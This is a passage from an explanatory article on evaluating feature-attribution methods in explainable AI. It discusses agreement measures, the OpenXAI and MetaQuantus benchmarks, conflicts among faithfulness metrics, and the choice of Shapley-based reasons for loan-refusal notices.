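| Feature agreement | features in both top-three lists | 2/3 |
| Sign agreement | shared features with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Rank agreement | shared features in the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | shared features with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order, out of all six pairs | 4/6 |
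| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient over all four features | 0.6 |

Rank agreement is very strict. Income and debt only swap places, but neither counts, while the rank correlation is still 0.6.

The measures also give different values by chance. One of the study's datasets, COMPAS, has seven features, and the main analysis uses k = 5. Two random top-five lists share 71% of their features on average and can't share fewer than 60%, while random rankings have an average rank agreement of 14%. Krishna and colleagues report higher values for feature agreement than for rank agreement, but random attributions would show the same pattern. They treat any agreement below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement, but for feature agreement on COMPAS, that threshold is barely above chance.

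### Where the methods disagree

The study compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Its four datasets covered criminal defendants (COMPAS), German loan applicants, news articles and ImageNet photographs.

On the tables of defendants and applicants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs agreed much less. This matches the distinction between local and global attributions. In the investor example from Ancona and colleagues, the gradient ranks the second investment highest, while gradient times input ranks the first highest. Both rankings are correct, so a data scientist doesn't have to reject either one when they disagree.

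Other results show disagreement that is harder to dismiss. On news articles, with k = 11, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top image segments. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001 across pixels, and other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly. A few large segments are easier to rank consistently than thousands of pixels, so the choice of features affects how much disagreement a study finds.

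### How practitioners chose

In a second study, 25 people saw five pairs of conflicting explanations for a neural network trained on COMPAS. Twelve of them had also taken part in the interviews. When participants noticed a disagreement, they favoured Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time.

A third of the reasons participants gave concerned the method's theory or publication date. In another 32%, they said that an explanation matched their intuition, and in 23%, that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Relying on intuition is risky. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and suggested that the data might be biased. If the network does rely on race, choosing an explanation that seems more plausible would hide the problem.

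Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements, 12 (86%) used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve them in their own work. The other two suggested using a metric such as fidelity.

### What OpenXAI measures

OpenXAI (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for explanations of tabular models, offers such metrics. It includes seven real datasets, with between 768 and 102,209 rows, and one synthetic dataset. Each comes with a trained logistic regression and a trained neural network. OpenXAI scores the six explanation methods from Krishna's study, plus a random attribution, and researchers can compare their own methods with these on public leaderboards.

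There are 11 metrics. Six are the agreement measures above, applied to an attribution and a ground-truth explanation. Two need no ground truth:

- The prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds a little random noise to the top-ranked features and measures how much the predicted probability changes. Higher is better.
- The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) does the same to all other features. Lower is better.

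The other three measure stability. Relative input stability, for example, divides the relative change in the attribution by the relative change in the input and takes the largest ratio. Users can also compare any metric between groups, such as men and women, to see whether one group gets worse explanations. On an income dataset, gradient times input and SHAP had some of the largest gaps.

The table shows results for logistic regression. The first two columns of scores come from HELOC, a credit dataset with 23 features, and the last comes from the synthetic data.

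| Method | Feature agreement (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | Relative input stability, logarithm (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.000 | 0.076 | 2.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 1.17 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 0.076 | 9.69 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 | 9.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.205 | 0.046 | 2.50 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 | 9.35 |
| Random attribution | 0.149 | 0.039 | 11.58 |

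SmoothGrad scores perfectly on feature agreement but close to a random attribution on stability, probably because of its random noise. If an attribution varies by 1% from run to run and the input changes by 0.0001%, the ratio of the two changes is 10,000, whose natural logarithm is 9.2. Integrated Gradients was the most stable method on average over all datasets. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did best on PGI when Agarwal and colleagues averaged over all datasets and both types of model.

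The perfect scores are weak evidence of a method's quality, because the ground truth in this comparison is the list of the model's coefficients wᵢ. A logistic regression with predicted probability p has the gradient p(1 − p)wᵢ, which ranks the features exactly as the coefficients do, so the gradient can't fail. Gradient times input ranks features by wᵢxᵢ, which correctly answers a different question, but it scores barely better than chance. PGI isn't independent evidence either, because adding equal-sized noise to each feature changes the output most for those with the largest coefficients.

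The perfect score for Integrated Gradients almost certainly means that OpenXAI left out the multiplication by the input minus the baseline, an option that Captum also offers. With the multiplication, the standard version ranks a logistic regression's features by wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), so it shouldn't match the coefficients on every input. Krishna and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients agreed with gradient times input, so they must have kept the multiplication. The two teams overlap, yet "Integrated Gradients" seems to refer to a local method (without the multiplication) in one paper and a global method (with it) in the other.

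Agarwal and colleagues write that they average feature agreement over all possible values of k. With 23 features, a random attribution would score about 0.52 under that definition. The paper reports 0.149, which fits an average over k = 1 to 6, about a quarter of the features. Anyone who follows the text instead of the code will get different numbers.

### Does the model use the features that made the labels?

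The synthetic data come with another kind of ground truth, the features that determined the labels. Suppose the labels depend on features A and B, which are strongly correlated with C and D. A network can learn to use C and D instead and still be accurate. A correct explanation of that network would highlight C and D, but the benchmark would mark it as wrong. Agarwal and colleagues raise this objection against an earlier benchmark, XAI-Bench.

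OpenXAI's own generator, SynthGauss, avoids correlations by drawing points from well-separated clusters in which all features are independent. Each cluster has a mask of ones and zeros that marks which features influence its labels, and those features get random weights between −1 and 1. The mask is the ground-truth explanation for every point in the cluster.

Agarwal and colleagues write that any accurate model trained on these data will follow the ground truth, but the theorem they cite covers only the most accurate model. About one influential feature in ten has a weight between −0.1 and 0.1. A network could leave out such a feature with little loss of accuracy, yet the mask treats it the same as any other influential feature.

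Separate clusters create another problem, which a small example can show. One cluster is around (6, 0), and its labels depend only on x₂. The other is around (0, 6), and its labels depend only on x₁. Consider two networks:

- Network A outputs x₂ if x₂ is below 3, and x₁ otherwise.
- Network B outputs x₂ if x₁ is above 3, and x₁ otherwise.

A and B agree on nearly all the data, and both output 1 at (6, 1). Setting x₁ to zero leaves A's output at 1 but lowers B's to 0, because B assigns the new point to the other cluster. Occlusion therefore returns (0, 1) for A, which matches the mask, and (1, 1) for B, which doesn't match it, although both attributions are correct.

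*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) concludes that a genuine ground-truth explanation requires perfect knowledge of the model. Logistic regressions and networks with weights set by hand meet this condition. But even perfect knowledge doesn't always single out one attribution. We know the full formula of the two-feature network used throughout, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), yet (0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) are both defensible attributions at (1, 1). Benchmark designers who control the model therefore also have to state which question their ground truth answers.

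### MetaQuantus: testing the metrics

For most networks there is no ground truth at all, so nobody can check directly whether a metric gives the right score. Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus to check for two faults instead. A metric should hardly react to changes too small to affect the prediction, and it should react clearly to changes large enough to alter the predicted class. The test works as follows:

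1. Compute explanations with several methods and score them with the metric.
2. Make a small change. Either add noise of up to 0.001 to each pixel, or multiply each weight of the network by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.001.
3. Compute and score the explanations again.
4. Repeat with a large change, such as pixel noise of up to 1 or a standard deviation of 2 for the weights.

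The comparison produces four numbers between 0 and 1, which MetaQuantus averages to get an overall score. After a small change, it computes the p-value of a Wilcoxon test, which is low if the scores have shifted systematically, and the share of explanation methods that keep their place in the ranking. After a large change, it computes 1 minus the p-value and the share of explanations whose scores got worse. In one of the two ImageNet tests, for example, pixel flipping got 0.515, 0.719, 1.000 and 0.863, for an overall score of 0.774.

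The table shows eight of the ten metrics tested on ImageNet. Where a cell has two numbers, one comes from the test that changes the pixels and the other from the test that changes the weights.

| Metric | Overall score, average of both tests | Same place after a small change | Worse score after a large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.698 | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.57, 0.86 |
| Model randomisation test | 0.697 | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.72, 0.54 |
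| Sparseness | 0.636 | 0.87, 0.86 | 0.65, 0.40 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.610 | 0.94, 0.92 | 0.45, 0.02 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.580 | 0.75, 0.77 | 0.57, 0.36 |
| Complexity | 0.562 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.23, 0.12 |
| Pointing game | 0.537 | 0.90, 0.94 | 0.20, 0.03 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.480 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.47, 0.55 |

One faithfulness metric is at the top and another is at the bottom. This experiment ranked only three explanation methods, so if the ranking were random, each method would keep its place a third of the time. Faithfulness correlation scored 0.34 and 0.33, almost exactly that. With this metric, a change too small to affect the prediction reshuffled the methods about as much as chance would. Chance also seemed the most likely explanation for the unstable rankings in the Quantus tutorial, which used the same metric.

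The pointing game rarely gave a worse score after a large change. Hedström and colleagues suspect this happens because even a scattered attribution often has its highest value inside a large object. Reactivity improved on a dataset with smaller objects. The metric also has only two possible values per explanation, so ties are common, and a tie counts as a failure to react.

In the MetaQuantus experiments, randomisation and robustness metrics were the most reliable and complexity metrics the least, averaged over four datasets. Many of the differences on ImageNet are small compared with the standard deviations, which range from 0.03 to 0.10.

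The paper notes that no metric reached the ideal score of 1, but the formula makes this almost impossible. If a small change moves scores up and down at random, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a perfectly resilient metric would average about 0.5 for this component unless its scores didn't move at all. In the ImageNet results, 15 of the 20 values are between 0.45 and 0.60. The Complexity metric got only 0.17 and 0.22, although the ranking it produced didn't change, presumably because the noise shifted nearly all its scores slightly in the same direction.

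Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid. For example, a metric could ignore the explanation and return the network's probability for the originally predicted class. Its score would hardly react to small changes and would usually fall once a large change altered the prediction. The ranking of explanation methods would stay the same because all of them would be tied. MetaQuantus would rate this metric highly, although it measures nothing about the explanation.

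### Rankings across models and datasets

Larger studies have checked whether the ranking of explanation methods holds across settings. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) introduces Meta-Rank, a benchmark that uses deletion tests in both removal orders to score eight explanation methods on six network architectures and four image datasets. The rankings often differed between settings, but they were very consistent across networks saved at different points of the same training run. Chance is unlikely to explain this consistency, unless the networks were tested on the same images and so shared the same chance effects. Earlier proposals for making evaluation consistent did no better than simple baselines once the researchers added more varied models and datasets.

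*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) found similar variation with satellite and aerial images. The table shows the best method on each of three datasets according to two faithfulness metrics, faithfulness estimate and IROF, which removes image segments step by step.

| Dataset | Best on faithfulness estimate | Best on IROF |
|---|---|---|
| BEN-v2.0 | Grad-CAM | DeepLIFT |
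| DG-ML | occlusion | occlusion |
| FBP-ML | occlusion | Grad-CAM |

The metrics ranked the same method first on only one dataset. Grad-CAM was much more consistent on localisation, where it ranked first in five of six comparisons.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) presents LATEC, a benchmark that also covers three-dimensional data. It compares methods by rank because raw scores from different metrics aren't directly comparable and a few extreme values can dominate an average. It also tests whether metrics agree more than chance would predict. If three metrics rank a method second, second and third, the variance of its ranks is small. If they rank it first, second and ninth, the variance may be no smaller than for random rankings, and the average rank of four doesn't reflect any of the three results.

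### Why faithfulness metrics conflict

Noise is one source of conflict, but metrics can disagree even when they contain no randomness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* constructs a model with four features whose output is 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three attributions compete, and infidelity here removes one feature at a time:

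| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall if only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Fall without the top two features (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Q: (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| R: (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one metric. P exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature individually, but its top two features produce an output of only 1 on their own. Q's top two features come closest to reproducing the full output on their own, and removing R's top two lowers the output most. The metrics in the last two columns are called sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

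The paper breaks each metric into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. It describes eight metrics this way and sorts them into three groups. The first checks whether attributions predict changes in the output, the second whether the output depends on the selected features, and the third whether those features are enough or the others don't matter. Readers can't tell from an attribution alone which of these claims is intended, so the paper treats faithfulness as an incomplete requirement and recommends choosing a metric according to the claim that people will take from the explanation.

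Averaging the metrics' ranks produces a single ranking, but it depends on how many metrics of each kind the developers happened to include. In the example, the average ranks are 2.33 for P, 1.67 for Q and 2 for R, so Q ranks first. If the toolkit had two more metrics that ranked the attributions as comprehensiveness does, R would rank first with 1.6, against 1.8 for Q. Averaging makes sense for repeated measurements of one quantity, where random errors partly cancel, but these metrics measure different quantities.

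Hedström and colleagues advise against relying on a single category of metrics. Reporting several metrics separately satisfies both recommendations. The chosen metric also has to be reliable enough. Faithfulness correlation could match a user's question and still be useless if the ranking it produces changes with every run.

The paper's selection rules are part of the reason it can claim that these metrics share one concept of faithfulness. The rules allow only metrics that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs, which excludes ROAR because it retrains the network. Researchers who defend LRP as an explanation of how neurons pass messages would dispute that outputs alone can show whether an explanation is faithful.

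### Reasons for refusing a loan

US lenders that refuse an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. These notices are meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants find errors or improve their record. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a way to select these reasons when a complex model makes the decision, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their method groups related features into factors and computes Shapley values for the difference between the applicant's score and the score of an approved reference profile. The factors with the highest values become the stated reasons.

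The choice of reference profile, which acts as the baseline, can change the main reason given in the notice. Suppose an applicant has 3 years of credit history and uses 60% of the available credit. Each missing year of history adds 0.2 to the default-risk score, and each extra percentage point of credit use adds 0.04. Compared with a barely approved applicant with 4 years of history and 40% credit use, history contributes 0.2 and credit use 0.8, so the main reason is credit use. Compared with a very strong applicant with 15 years and 20%, history contributes 2.4 and credit use 1.6, so the main reason is history.

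*Navigating Disagreement* argues for a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. One method suggested in the official guidance also compares the applicant with people at or just above the passing score. The Wells Fargo method allows this choice, but the researchers' own example uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

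Interactions between factors are harder to handle. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

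Different claims lead to different notices:

| Claim that the notice makes | Factors named | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| These factors have the largest shares of the difference | late payments, inquiries | 3 and 2.5 |
| Correcting any one of these would help most | history, credit use | 4 each |
| Correcting both of these would help most | late payments, and either history or credit use | 3 + 4 = 7 |

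If three metrics based on these claims were averaged, the applicant wouldn't know which claim the notice makes. But choosing one claim doesn't always produce a usable rule. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one doesn't remove the penalty, so a method that corrects one factor at a time gives both a score of zero. Occlusion had the same problem with the two-feature network. The paper doesn't settle how a notice should treat such interactions, and the official guidance doesn't require any particular method for selecting reasons.
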